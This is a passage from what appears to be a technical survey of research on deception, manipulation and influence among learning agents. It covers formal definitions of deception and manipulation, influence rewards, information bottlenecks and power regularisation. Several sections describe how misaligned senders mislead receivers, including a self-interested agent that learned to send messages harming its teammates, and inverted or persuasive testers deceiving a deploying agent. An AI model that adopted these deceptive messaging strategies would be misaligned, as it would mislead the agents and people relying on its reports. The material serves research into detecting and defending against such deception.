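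Ward and colleagues' definition leads to a behavioural test that doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on such levels, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

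They also tried the test on GPT-4, in a handful of illustrative conversations. When a user who suspected a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model urged the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. The test therefore counts getting an ambulance to the user as an intended outcome. In another conversation, the model had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said it, but kept hinting when the user said "apple".

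A third case shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user how. More plausibly, the added sentence revealed what the text was about. The same problem could arise when an auditor tells a tester that a change will ship whatever it reports, because the tester's behaviour may change for other reasons. The auditor could also miss a tester that was trying to persuade, because a tester whose report no longer affects the outcome has no particular reason to become honest. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches their definition only for agents that respond optimally to every intervention and switch policy only for a strict gain.

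Deception adds conditions on belief. The definition comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, and Sahbane and colleagues restate it. A sender deceives a receiver about a claim if three things hold:

- The sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision.
- The receiver believes the claim, and the claim is false.
- The sender does not believe the claim.

Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would if it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.

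These conditions separate cases that influence scores can't. When the persuasive tester calls a faulty change "sound", the deploying agent ships it, as it would if it had seen that the change was sound. This is deception, because the tester knows the change is faulty and wants it shipped. The weak test suite calls the same share of changes "sound", but it would have reported a fault if its tests had found one. It therefore believes its own report and isn't deceiving the deploying agent. A saboteur that inverts its messages is deceptive, but a program with a flipped output bit isn't if it has no goal, because it then has no intent to deceive.

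However, the definition of belief is coarse. The deploying agent correctly takes the persuasive tester's "sound" to mean even odds, but it counts as having a false belief because it ships, as it would if it were certain. The definition also doesn't cover the sender in the three-state game that uses one message for the first two states. The receiver takes the compromise act, which it wouldn't take if it had observed either state, so it counts as having no false belief about which one is true.

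Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a safeguard for training. Their program checks each candidate policy for deception in every possible situation. If the policy passes, the agent adopts it; if not, the agent keeps an earlier policy that the designer knows to be safe. The signaller learned the best honest policy in both of their games, including the second, where removing the path had left it with nothing to learn. The check was feasible because the games had one step, few situations and an opponent with a fixed policy. Larger problems would probably require checking a sample of situations, which could miss a rare deception.

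### Four aspects of manipulation

Deception is only one form of manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of somebody who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real, recent crashes. They describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if influencing people raises the reward the system receives in training. A system has intent if its behaviour looks like part of a plan for achieving some objective, and covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues were writing about human receivers, but the four aspects also show where the testers differ:

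| Tester | Incentive to influence the action | Intent | Covert | Accuracy lost compared with honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, paid for correct decisions | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Persuasive, with a known rule | Yes | Yes | No | 0.30 |
| Inverted by a saboteur | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| Inverted by a fault, with no goal | No | No | Does not apply | 1.00 |

Carroll and colleagues find problems with every aspect of the definition of manipulation. An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, since an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance, and a language model may imitate manipulative text from its training data. A definition that leaves out intent would include accidents, such as a harmful message that an agent tries once while exploring. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, and some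 proposed definitions of it require access to what the system believes and wants.

They think manipulation probably has to be covert, because a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. On that view, the persuasive tester isn't manipulating the deploying agent, which knows the tester's rule and chooses to follow it. The earlier definition, which compares the outcome with that of an honest message, does count this as manipulation. The choice of definition affects whether disclosing the rule would be enough of a remedy, and here the agent already knows the rule. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the Act's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques. It accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

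Harm is measured against a baseline, as it was for the four testers. For people, Carroll and colleagues consider using the person's initial state, but people change without being manipulated, and many changes are good for them. Another possible baseline is what would have happened without the system, but this requires deciding what would have taken the system's place. Some researchers avoid these judgements by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. That definition would count the honest tester as manipulative, along with a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more.

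## Training with information terms

To remove an agent's incentive to influence others, a designer needs a correct causal diagram and a suitable baseline. Adding an influence score to the training objective is simpler, because it requires only a way to estimate the score. The agent then learns to maximise:

task reward + w × information term

A positive weight w rewards information or influence, and a negative one penalises it. The effect also depends on what the term measures and which agent trains on it:

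| Agent in training | What the term measures | Positive weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | How much its messages depend on what it knows | It sends more informative messages | It sends fewer bits |
| Sender | How much its messages change the receiver's action | It seeks influence | It avoids influence |
| Receiver | How much messages change its own action | It listens more | It responds less |

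Several experiments used positive weights because agents that learn from scratch often fail to communicate at all. Researchers who penalised the information in messages mostly wanted to save bandwidth.

### Rewarding senders for influence

Jaques and colleagues tested their influence reward in two games in which five agents collect apples worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't harvest while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so greedy harvesting destroys the supply. Each agent keeps what it collects, so their goals partly conflict.

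Each agent had one policy for acting and another for choosing a symbol, which the other agents saw at the next step. The acting policy trained only on the game's own reward, e. The message policy trained on:

r = αe + βc

Here c is the single-message influence score from the section on changing the message, summed over the other agents. In Cleanup, the best setting had α = 0, so the message policy trained on influence alone.

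By the end of training, agents with a message channel and an influence reward collected 166 points as a group in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest. Standard agents with neither collected 89 and 485. For most of training, the agents with both also outscored those with only the message channel.

Jaques and colleagues then sampled 100 experimental conditions, which differed in training settings and random seeds. Agents more influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers took this as evidence that influential messages contained useful information. The Harvest correlation is weak, accounting for only about 12% of the variation in reward. Some training settings may also have helped agents learn in general, which could have raised both influence and reward.

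### Can a receiver simply ignore useless messages?

An agent can gain influence by helping or harming others. In one small test, an agent that could release another from a box did so in 88% of runs when rewarded for influence, and never when rewarded only for its own apples. The same formula might also reward an agent for locking others in a box.

Jaques and colleagues accept that this problem affects actions but argue that messages avoid it. The receiver can ignore a message, and the policy that chooses its actions is trained only on the receiver's own reward. The receiver should therefore learn to respond only to messages that help it, so a sender would have to send useful messages to influence it.

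The argument works only if the receiver has learned how the sender uses its messages now. Jaques and colleagues partly concede this by saying that one-off encounters may not offer the same protection as their setting, where agents meet repeatedly and an unreliable sender would lose influence over time. The receiver must also keep learning. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task, the teammates recovered most of their losses only after they resumed training. If the deploying agent's policy were fixed, the inverted tester would earn the same influence reward as the honest one.

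Continued learning protects the receiver only against doing worse than it would with no messages. Suppose a tester earns nothing except an influence reward, measured against its usual mix of messages. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of all changes ship, which the tester can achieve by calling every sound change and 2/7 of the faulty ones "sound". The deploying agent learns that "sound" is right 60% of the time, so it has good reason to follow the message. It makes the right decision for 80% of changes, compared with 70% without messages and 100% with honest ones. Even a tester that also earns 1 for each correct decision will call some faulty changes "sound" if the influence reward is worth more than about 0.82 per bit.

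In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) examine a case that especially favours the receiver, which always knows the sender's current messaging rule and responds optimally. The sender learns by trial and error in a version of Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. They show that no rule is stable when the sender wants higher actions than the receiver does. In their simulations, the sender used one message for all states above a threshold. Below it, the sender kept exaggerating and the receiver kept adjusting, so the meanings of the messages changed constantly, but communication stayed close to full disclosure. Both agents did better than in the best equilibrium of the original game. This supports the idea that a receiver that adapts fast enough can benefit from a misaligned sender, but a deployed receiver rarely knows the sender's current rule.

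### Rewarding signalling and listening

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) gave the sender and the receiver separate training terms to help them start communicating. Starting is hard because a receiver has no reason to read random symbols, and a sender has no reason to make its symbols meaningful if the receiver ignores them.

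The sender's term rewards it for using a wide range of symbols overall while being fairly predictable in any given situation. Together, these produce high mutual information between its messages and what it has experienced. Maximising the mutual information directly gave poor results, so the term instead sets a target for the randomness of messages within each situation, typically half the maximum entropy.

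The receiver's term rewards it for acting differently because of messages:

listening reward = Σ |π(a | history with messages) − π(a | history without messages)|

The sum runs over the receiver's possible actions, and π is the receiver's policy. The term resembles CIC but takes into account all the messages so far, not just the latest one.

In the first task, the sender saw one handwritten digit and the receiver saw another, and the receiver had to name their sum. In the second, called Treasure Hunt, one agent could easily find which of four tunnels held treasure but could never reach it. The other could reach the treasure but needed a long search to find it alone. Each setting had 50 runs:

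| Training term | Digit runs that learned to communicate | Treasure runs that learned to communicate | Average treasure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the sender for influence, as Jaques and colleagues had done. The agents did not learn to communicate in any of the digit runs, and there was no significant gain in Treasure Hunt. They explain that when the receiver is fixed, the most influential messages have no relation to what the sender sees. The sender only has to find the symbols that the receiver reacts to most.

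The listening term has a similar weakness. Eccles and colleagues write that most ways of letting messages affect actions are "actively unhelpful", especially before the sender has developed a good code. They expected the terms only to get the agents using the channel. The task reward could then make the messages useful.

To check that the messages had an effect, Eccles and colleagues took over the channel in Treasure Hunt after 100 steps and sent a constant symbol that usually indicated a particular tunnel. In a typical run, the agent that collects treasure then took 36 steps on average to get most of the way down that tunnel, to a point just too far away to see any treasure at the bottom. Without the interference, it took 101. A misaligned sender could presumably use the same symbol to draw a fixed receiver into an empty tunnel, though the test wasn't meant as an attack. Eccles and colleagues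 warn that both terms could make an agent easier to exploit when goals partly conflict, but suggest that the danger may be limited because the terms mainly matter at the start of training.

Rewards for signalling remain in use. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, trains a network to predict senders' actions from their messages and uses it to raise the mutual information between the two. The scrambled-message experiments by Lowe and colleagues showed that high mutual information between a sender's messages and actions does not establish that receivers respond to the messages.

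An agent can also use influence to choose whom to listen to. In *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020), an agent asks a neighbour for information only if it predicts that the neighbour's action would change its own policy by more than a set amount. When seven agents had to occupy seven landmarks, they covered 6.13 on average with this rule and 4.69 when they always asked every neighbour they could see. All the agents shared a goal, however. In a team with a misaligned member, the rule would still select neighbours by their predicted influence, regardless of their goals.

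### Penalising the bits in a message

An information bottleneck trains a system to keep the information that helps with its task and discard the rest. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, applied this idea to messages between agents. They show that limited bandwidth restricts the entropy of messages, H(m):

H(m) ≤ (2B log₂ K)/n + d log₂ Δ

B is the bandwidth, K is the number of signal levels, n is the number of messages per second, d is how many numbers each message contains, and Δ is the size of the steps to which the system rounds them. To keep entropy low, each sender maximises:

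expected task reward − β I(H;M)

In this objective, H stands for everything the sender observes and receives, M is its message, and β sets the price of information. The mutual information is hard to calculate because it depends on how often each message occurs overall. Wang and colleagues replace that unknown distribution with a fixed bell curve, z:

I(H;M) ≤ average of D( p(m | h) ‖ z(m) )

Any fixed choice of z gives an upper limit, so lowering the right-hand side also lowers the limit on the information sent.

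The software example shows how little this penalty depends on honesty. Suppose a tester's message is a number close to +2 for a sound change and −2 for a faulty one, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is:

½ (2² + 0.5² − 1 − ln 0.5²) = 2.32 nats

An inverted tester swaps the signs, but its penalty is also 2.32 nats because the formula squares the mean. A tester that always sends +2 has the same penalty, although its messages contain no information about the changes. With the exact mutual information, that tester would have no penalty, but it would still mislead a fixed receiver.

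Wang and colleagues tested the method on navigation, pursuit and battles in the video game StarCraft II. In pursuit, they matched predators trained with each of five methods against prey trained with each of the same five. Predators trained with the bottleneck scored highest against four of the five kinds of prey. In navigation, agents trained with a bottleneck coped better with reduced bandwidth. A moderate penalty worked best, because a high one removed useful information and a low one left in noise. Although the prey were opponents, no sender tried to mislead its own team.

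Their system also has a scheduler, which collects every agent's message and sends each agent a combined version. Garrido-Merchán points out that such a central module can achieve outcomes that agents could not reach just by sharing a random signal, but only if each agent is better off reporting truthfully. Neither training the channel nor adding a penalty on bits ensures this.

More recent bottlenecks address other communication problems. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method of Wang and colleagues to handle messages that are cut short. Each message contains 32 numbers, but sometimes only the first few arrive. During training, an extra term penalises the sender when cutting a message lowers the team's estimated reward, so the sender learns to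 put the most useful information first. This made the team more reliable at the lowest bandwidths, but all its members shared one reward and none sent misleading messages. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a regulariser that lowered the entropy of messages in a StarCraft battle and narrowed their range from about ±10 to about ±4.

A misaligned sender does not have to train with any of these penalties. A limit built into the channel, such as the layer that Wang and colleagues use to reduce the variation in messages after training, would still apply to it. But even a one-bit message can fully control a receiver that has learned to obey it.

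### Penalising the receiver's response

A designer could limit influence directly by reversing the sign of the listening term that Eccles and colleagues used, so that the receiver loses reward whenever messages change its behaviour. The form of the penalty matters, as the software example shows for the case where half of all changes are sound.

Suppose the deploying agent trains with an honest tester and follows its messages with probability p. Its accuracy is p, and the listening term is 2p − 1. With a penalty weight of λ, it maximises:

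p − λ(2p − 1)

This is linear in p, so no weight λ makes a partial response the single best choice. The agent does best to follow every message if λ is below 0.5 and to ignore them all if λ is above 0.5.

A penalty on the mutual information between message and action produces a gradual change instead. The agent then maximises p − λ(ln 2 − H(p)), with entropy in nats, and its best choice is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/λ))

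| Penalty per nat (λ) | Influence left (nats) | Accuracy with the honest tester | Accuracy if the tester is later inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2.47 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The last row matches the strict limit of 0.02 nats from the section on guarantees. But a training penalty gives a weaker assurance than that limit, because the penalty applies only to messages the receiver encounters in training. If the honest tester never writes "emergency release", training doesn't penalise the receiver for obeying those words, and a misaligned sender could later discover that they work.

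### Separating intact messages from damaged ones

A designer could avoid this loss of accuracy by limiting only the influence of bad messages. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) do this for messages damaged by poor connections. They argue that compression alone doesn't make a team robust, since an unreliable link can lose the few messages that matter.

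Their method labels each link between two agents with ι, which is 1 if messages arrive intact and 0 if the link is lossy. The team then trains on:

r + Σ [ α ι I_low(message; action) − β (1 − ι) I_high(message; action) ]

Here r is the team's ordinary reward, and the sum covers every pair of sender and receiver. The first term in the brackets rewards receivers for responding to intact messages, and the second penalises them for responding to damaged ones. The exact mutual information is hard to calculate, so the method uses two estimates. Raising I_low, an approximate lower bound, should raise the true value, while lowering I_high, an approximate upper bound, should keep the true value down.

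Yang and colleagues tested the terms separately in a simulated chase in which the loss of messages depended on the distance between agents. In the harshest condition, the average rewards were:

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random message loss only | 68.7 |
| With the reward for using intact messages | 81.7 |
| With the penalty for using damaged messages | 120.4 |
| With both | 138.0 |

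The scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 64 to 88. In a second task, where agents spread out to cover landmarks, neither term alone changed the average score much, but together they raised it from about −144 to −128. The full method wasn't always best: in a third task, under the heaviest message loss, it scored −8.8, while agents trained with 80% of messages missing scored −6.8. One comparison is also hard to interpret, because a baseline that supposedly had no communication improved from 5.2 to 71.2 in the chase as the links got worse, and link quality shouldn't affect agents that don't exchange messages.

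Training requires knowing which links are lossy. A designer can write a rule to identify them, train a classifier to recognise them, or drop messages at random and record which ones were lost. Results improved when the message losses in training matched those in the test. In the landmark task with moderate message loss, the reward rose from −127.6 with random losses in training to −98.0 with matching ones.

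Because the label describes the link and not the sender, a lie sent over a good connection would be labelled ι = 1, and the method would reward the receiver for following it. To use the same formula against misaligned senders, a designer would need to label examples of their messages during training, and the receiver would need to recognise such messages later. Noise can be visible in a damaged message, but an inverted tester's "sound" looks exactly like an honest tester's.

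### Tests with a misaligned partner

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a team with an information penalty on messages and then tested it against a misaligned sender. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) had already warned that coordination rapidly breaks down as malicious messages spread through a team. Sreenivas and Larson trained a misaligned sender with a learning receiver, but they studied payment for advice as the remedy.

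The closest test concerns actions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, which first appeared as a 2023 preprint, penalise the mutual information between agents' histories and their actions. Each agent's history consists of its past observations and actions, including any effects of its partners' behaviour that it has seen. The team maximises:

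r − λ I(histories; actions)

The penalty keeps agents close to their average behaviour, so they react less strongly to anything unusual. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the training objective with this penalty is a lower bound on a measure that combines normal performance and performance with worst-case partners.

They trained teams without any adversary, then froze the teams' policies and trained an adversary controlling one member to do as much damage as possible. They tested this in six StarCraft II tasks, giving every team additional agents because the original tasks were impossible with an adversary on the team. The penalised teams withstood the attacks better than teams trained with four other methods designed for robustness. In a test with ten real robots that had to gather in one place, the penalised team's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the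 best alternative.

Li and colleagues varied the weight of the penalty in one task. Weights up to 0.0005 made the team more robust and slightly improved normal cooperation. Above that, performance collapsed both with and without an adversary, so a designer could detect an excessive penalty without having an adversary to test against. However, the adversary worked through its actions and sent no messages. The penalty also covered everything in an agent's history, so it discouraged agents from responding to their own observations as well as to their partners.

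The experiments differ in what went wrong during testing:

| Experiment | Information term | Problem in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Rewards the sender's influence | Partly conflicting goals, but no sender trained to mislead |
| Eccles and colleagues | Rewards signalling and listening | None, apart from the check with a constant symbol |
| Wang and colleagues | Penalises bits in messages | Less bandwidth |
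| Vindbjerg and colleagues | Penalises bits in messages | Messages cut short |
| Yang and colleagues | Rewards use of intact messages and penalises use of damaged ones | Lossy links |
| Li and colleagues | Penalises response to history | A teammate that acts against the team |

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses mutual information in the attacker's objective. The attacker chooses actions and alters observations to reduce the mutual information between agents, and the team learns to cope with the disruption. A misaligned sender has almost the opposite aim, because it can steer its teammates only while they keep responding to it.

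Research on image classifiers gives another reason to test bottlenecks directly. *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication* (Furutanpey, 2024) reports that bottlenecks provide some resilience to manipulated inputs, but that using generative models to extract and recover the important information creates new weaknesses. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (2021) concludes that earlier work overestimated the robustness of classifiers with information bottlenecks. Attackers often search for harmful inputs by following a model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. In some models these gradients are uninformative, so the attack fails even though harmful inputs still exist. A message bottleneck could pass a test for the same reason if the misaligned sender learned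 what to write by following gradients through the receiver.

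## Training with a penalty on the damage a partner could do

The penalties in the previous section depend on how strongly an agent responds, regardless of what is at stake. A message that sends a robot down the longer of two corridors can incur as large a penalty as one that sends it down a stairwell. Power regularisation instead penalises the amount of reward a partner could destroy. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) developed the method for partners that act harmfully. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (Piazza, Karimi and colleagues, 2024; retitled in 2025 from *The Power in Communication*) extends it to messages. Its experiments come closest to testing whether a team can learn in advance to withstand a misaligned sender.

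### How much a team can lose

The self-interested agent trained by Blumenkamp and Prorok also harmed its teammates more than communication had helped them in a variant of their coverage task, where agents earned a reward only for new cells in the right-hand half of a divided map. The cooperative agents averaged 52.9 with messages and 38.9 when trained without them, a gain of 14 points each from communication. After the self-interested agent joined and learned what to send, its teammates' average fell to 34.8, a loss of 18.1. The self-interested agent scored 90.9, compared with 27.6 when its messages were switched off.

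The newcomer learned to mislead through an unusual training signal. Reinforcement learning normally makes an agent's own actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. The newcomer also adjusted its messages to make its teammates' actions more likely when those actions led to better results for the newcomer. The direction of each update was:

g = E[ Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ(aⱼ) × A ]

The sum runs over every agent j in the team, πⱼ(aⱼ) is the probability of the action that agent took, and A is how much better than expected the newcomer did. Training changes only the newcomer's settings. The calculation has to pass through its teammates' networks because its messages feed into them, so the newcomer needs full access to those networks during training. The losses are therefore those a sender with this access can cause, and an outsider might do less damage.

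### Power over one step

Li and Dennis define the power of partner j over agent i as the reward i would lose if j acted against it for a single step:

power = [r + U(s′)] − min over a of [rₐ + U(s′ₐ)]

The first bracket is i's current reward, r, plus its expected future reward, U, from the next situation, s′, when j behaves as usual. The second bracket is the same total when j instead takes the action a that is worst for i. In both cases, all agents behave as usual from the next step on.

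Power is a relative measure. If every action open to the partner reduces the agent's reward by 10, the partner has no power, because the agent loses 10 whichever one it takes. A partner can also have complete influence and no power, for example if it decides which of two equally good routes the agent takes.

Each agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times its partner's power, added up over the episode. Li and Dennis illustrate the effect with a small game. An agent can play X, which earns 3 but leaves it open to attack, or Y, which earns 2 and is safe:

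| Agent's action | Reward normally | Reward if attacked | Partner's power | Score in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 − 3λ |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The agent prefers Y when 3 − 3λ is less than 2, or when λ exceeds 1/3. The score for X, 3 − 3λ, equals (1 − λ) × 3 + λ × 0, which is the average reward when the partner attacks with probability λ. In a one-step game, the penalty weight λ is therefore the probability of attack that the agent prepares for, which makes it easier to choose than a penalty per bit.

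A larger version of the game has six actions. One is the attack itself, and the other five let the agent give up reward gradually as the weight rises:

| Reward normally | Reward if attacked | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | below 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | above 1 |

Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every situation, including those the team would normally never reach. If the penalty applied only at the start, one harmful act by a partner would make the agent more trusting. The calculation assumes a single attack, so once that attack had happened, the agent would have no reason to protect itself. A group whose members had been working separately for safety would then go back to a fragile assembly line just after one of them had failed.

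The penalty also makes it less obvious that training has a stable outcome. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary finite games, but here an agent's score depends on its partners' whole strategies, not just the actions they take. Li and Dennis solve this by constructing a second game, in which an adversary may take over one partner for one randomly chosen step. They prove that an agent's score in the second game matches its penalised score in the original, so an equilibrium always exists.

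### The tester again

In the software example, suppose 30% of changes are sound and the deploying agent earns 1 for each correct decision. If it follows every message from the honest tester, it earns 1 per change. The worst message would make it wrong every time, so the tester has a power of 1. If it ignores the tester and holds every change, it earns 0.7 per change and the tester has no power. After the penalty, the agent scores higher by listening when λ is below 0.3.

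If shipping a faulty change loses 100, the agent still earns 1 per change with honest messages. Under the worst messages, it would hold every sound change and ship every faulty one, losing an average of 70. The tester's power is therefore 71, and the agent stops listening once λ exceeds 0.3/71, or about 0.004. At λ = 0.05, the agent would trust the tester about ordinary changes and ignore it about dangerous ones. A penalty on bits would treat both cases the same, because the tester's influence is 0.881 bits in each.

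The penalty affects the persuasive tester in the same way as the effort of reading did. When a correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the deploying agent does equally well by following that tester or holding everything, but following it gives the tester a power of 0.7. Any positive penalty therefore makes holding the better choice.

If λ is below 0.3, a tester that is inverted after training can still mislead the deploying agent completely. Above 0.3, the agent is safe only because it ignores the tester's messages. The larger game allowed intermediate choices because it had intermediate actions, which the deploying agent doesn't have.

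### Two ways to train

Li and Dennis tried two training methods. The simpler one, sample-based power regularisation, has a probability λ at each step of replacing the partner's action with a harmful one. The other, power regularisation via intrinsic motivation, calculates the partner's power at every step and subtracts λ times that amount from the agent's reward. This second method needs a simulator that can return to the same situation and run a different action.

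Both methods use a second network that learns which action would do the most harm, so the program doesn't have to try every action. They also rely on a learned estimate of future reward. When Li and Dennis removed this estimate and played each episode out instead, training became so slow that the team earned nothing in the time allowed. Agents started training episodes from random situations, partly so they could learn to recover from a harmful act.

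### A shared cooking pot

The main test used a two-player kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each cook has a private pot some distance away, and they share a closer one in the middle. Neither cook can take an ingredient out of a pot, so a cook who drops a tomato into the other's onion soup ruins it.

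In 105 steps, the pair can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, eight if both use their private pots, and seven if they form an assembly line at the shared pot. The best plan therefore leaves one cook's work exposed to the other. With λ set to 0.25, the averages over five training runs were:

| Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
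| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| Random harmful actions | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| Penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

Each power figure is the sum of the possible losses at every step, so it can exceed the reward for the whole episode. The penalty reduced power over both cooks by about 60%. It also reduced task reward by 10%, which is roughly one soup out of nine.

A second version raised the stakes by treating the ingredients as chemicals that explode when mixed, with a penalty of 100,000. Li and Dennis lowered λ to 0.0001:

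| Training | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Random harmful actions | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Penalty at every step | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

When harmful actions occurred only once in 10,000 steps, about 99% of training episodes contained none, and the first method left the agents about as exposed as ordinary training did. The second method penalizes the agent at each step where the partner could cause an explosion, whether or not one happens. The penalty is 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 points, about as much as the whole team loses by giving up the shared pot. This comparison is the clearest evidence for calculating the possible damage directly when disasters are severe but rare.

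The agents became less exposed to a single harmful action, which is also what they trained to avoid. These results don't show how the team would have performed with a partner that stayed hostile for a whole episode.

### From actions to messages

A partner can harm the receiver through actions that change the world or through misleading messages that change what the receiver believes about it. Piazza and colleagues therefore combine both in a measure called communicative power. It is the receiver's expected reward with the partner's usual message and action, minus its expected reward after an adversarial message and the worst action. The program searches for the worst action, but the formula takes the adversarial message as given, so someone has to supply that message or train an agent to find it.

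In the door game described below, the receiver trained on a simpler quantity:

r + λ r_adv

Here r is the immediate reward with the usual partner, and r_adv is the immediate reward when the partner's message and action are both adversarial. Dividing the formula by 1 + λ gives a weighted average, with a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on the adversarial case. The door game uses λ = 0.75, which corresponds to preparing for a partner that is adversarial about 43% of the time. The formula uses the same symbol for the receiver's action in both terms, so it is unclear whether the receiver chooses again after reading the adversarial message. If it doesn't, the penalty captures little of the harm the message itself can do.

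### Two doors

In the door game, a red agent and a blue agent each have a door to open. A third agent sends the blue agent a message about whether the red agent is cooperative or adversarial. The blue agent can open its door at once or wait to see what happens to the red door. The reward is 1 divided by the number of steps taken after the first, which is for the message. If 50 steps pass, the reward is −1.

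| Training of the blue agent | Steps with a cooperative partner | Reward against a misleading partner | Steps against a misleading partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.00 | 0.368 | 3.64 |
| With the power penalty | 3.00 | 0.497 | 3.02 |

The penalised agent earned almost as much as the 0.499 earned by an agent trained directly against a misleading sender. It did this by waiting to see the red door, so it hardly needed the message. But a three-step episode can earn at most 1/2, compared with 1 for a two-step episode, so the penalty halved the best possible reward with a cooperative partner.

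That is a large loss for a gain of 0.129. If the partner is cooperative in a share h of episodes and misleading in the rest, ordinary training earns h + 0.368(1 − h) on average, and the penalised agent earns at most 0.5h + 0.497(1 − h). The penalised agent can earn more only when h is below about 0.2, so the partner must be misleading in more than about 80% of episodes. A designer might still accept the loss if being misled were much worse than the rewards in this game imply. The revised paper concludes that the method improves robustness "without sacrificing communication when beneficial", but in the door game the agent gave up a beneficial message.

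### Predators that stopped depending on messages

The results were better in the second game, in which three predators with limited vision search a grid for one prey and constantly exchange messages. With ordinary training, the predators always succeeded in cooperative tests, but their success rate fell to 0.84 when Piazza and colleagues switched the messages off, and to 0 in a competitive setting with messages on. Predators trained with a penalty weight of 0.25 succeeded every time in all three tests.

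Here the penalty did not lower success in the cooperative setting, probably because the predators could find the prey by searching. The jump from 0 to 1 is harder to interpret because the competitive setting changes what the predators are rewarded for, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of a misleading message. The success rate also doesn't measure how long the search took, so it would miss a delay like the one in the door game, even though each step lowers the predators' reward.

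The revised paper adds a grid-coverage task with up to three adversaries and reports that the penalty made the team more robust there too. The evidence is encouraging but narrow. The door game has one sender with two possible reports, so the worst message is easy to identify. In all these games, the agents can also do the task in some way without messages. Training with a penalty can make a receiver use its own observations, but it can't supply information that only the sender has. Piazza and colleagues note that the right weight depends on the environment and that, with immediate rewards, behaviour changed only when the penalty was large.

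### Repeated lies and groups of senders

Power measures the damage from one harmful step followed by a return to normal, so it can badly underestimate the damage a persistent sender could do. Suppose a deploying agent can undo one faulty release for a loss of 1, but a second faulty release in a row destroys a database, for a loss of 100. Before the tester has lied, its one-step power is about 1, because the calculation treats it as honest about the next change. Its power rises to about 100 only after the first lie. By then, the agent has already accepted the first faulty release and can protect itself only if it stops trusting the tester before accepting the second.

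A pairwise measure can also miss harm that requires several partners acting together, just as causal strength missed the influence of three messages tested one at a time. If a deploying agent follows the majority of three honest testers, each tester alone has zero power, but any two acting together can make the agent wrong every time.

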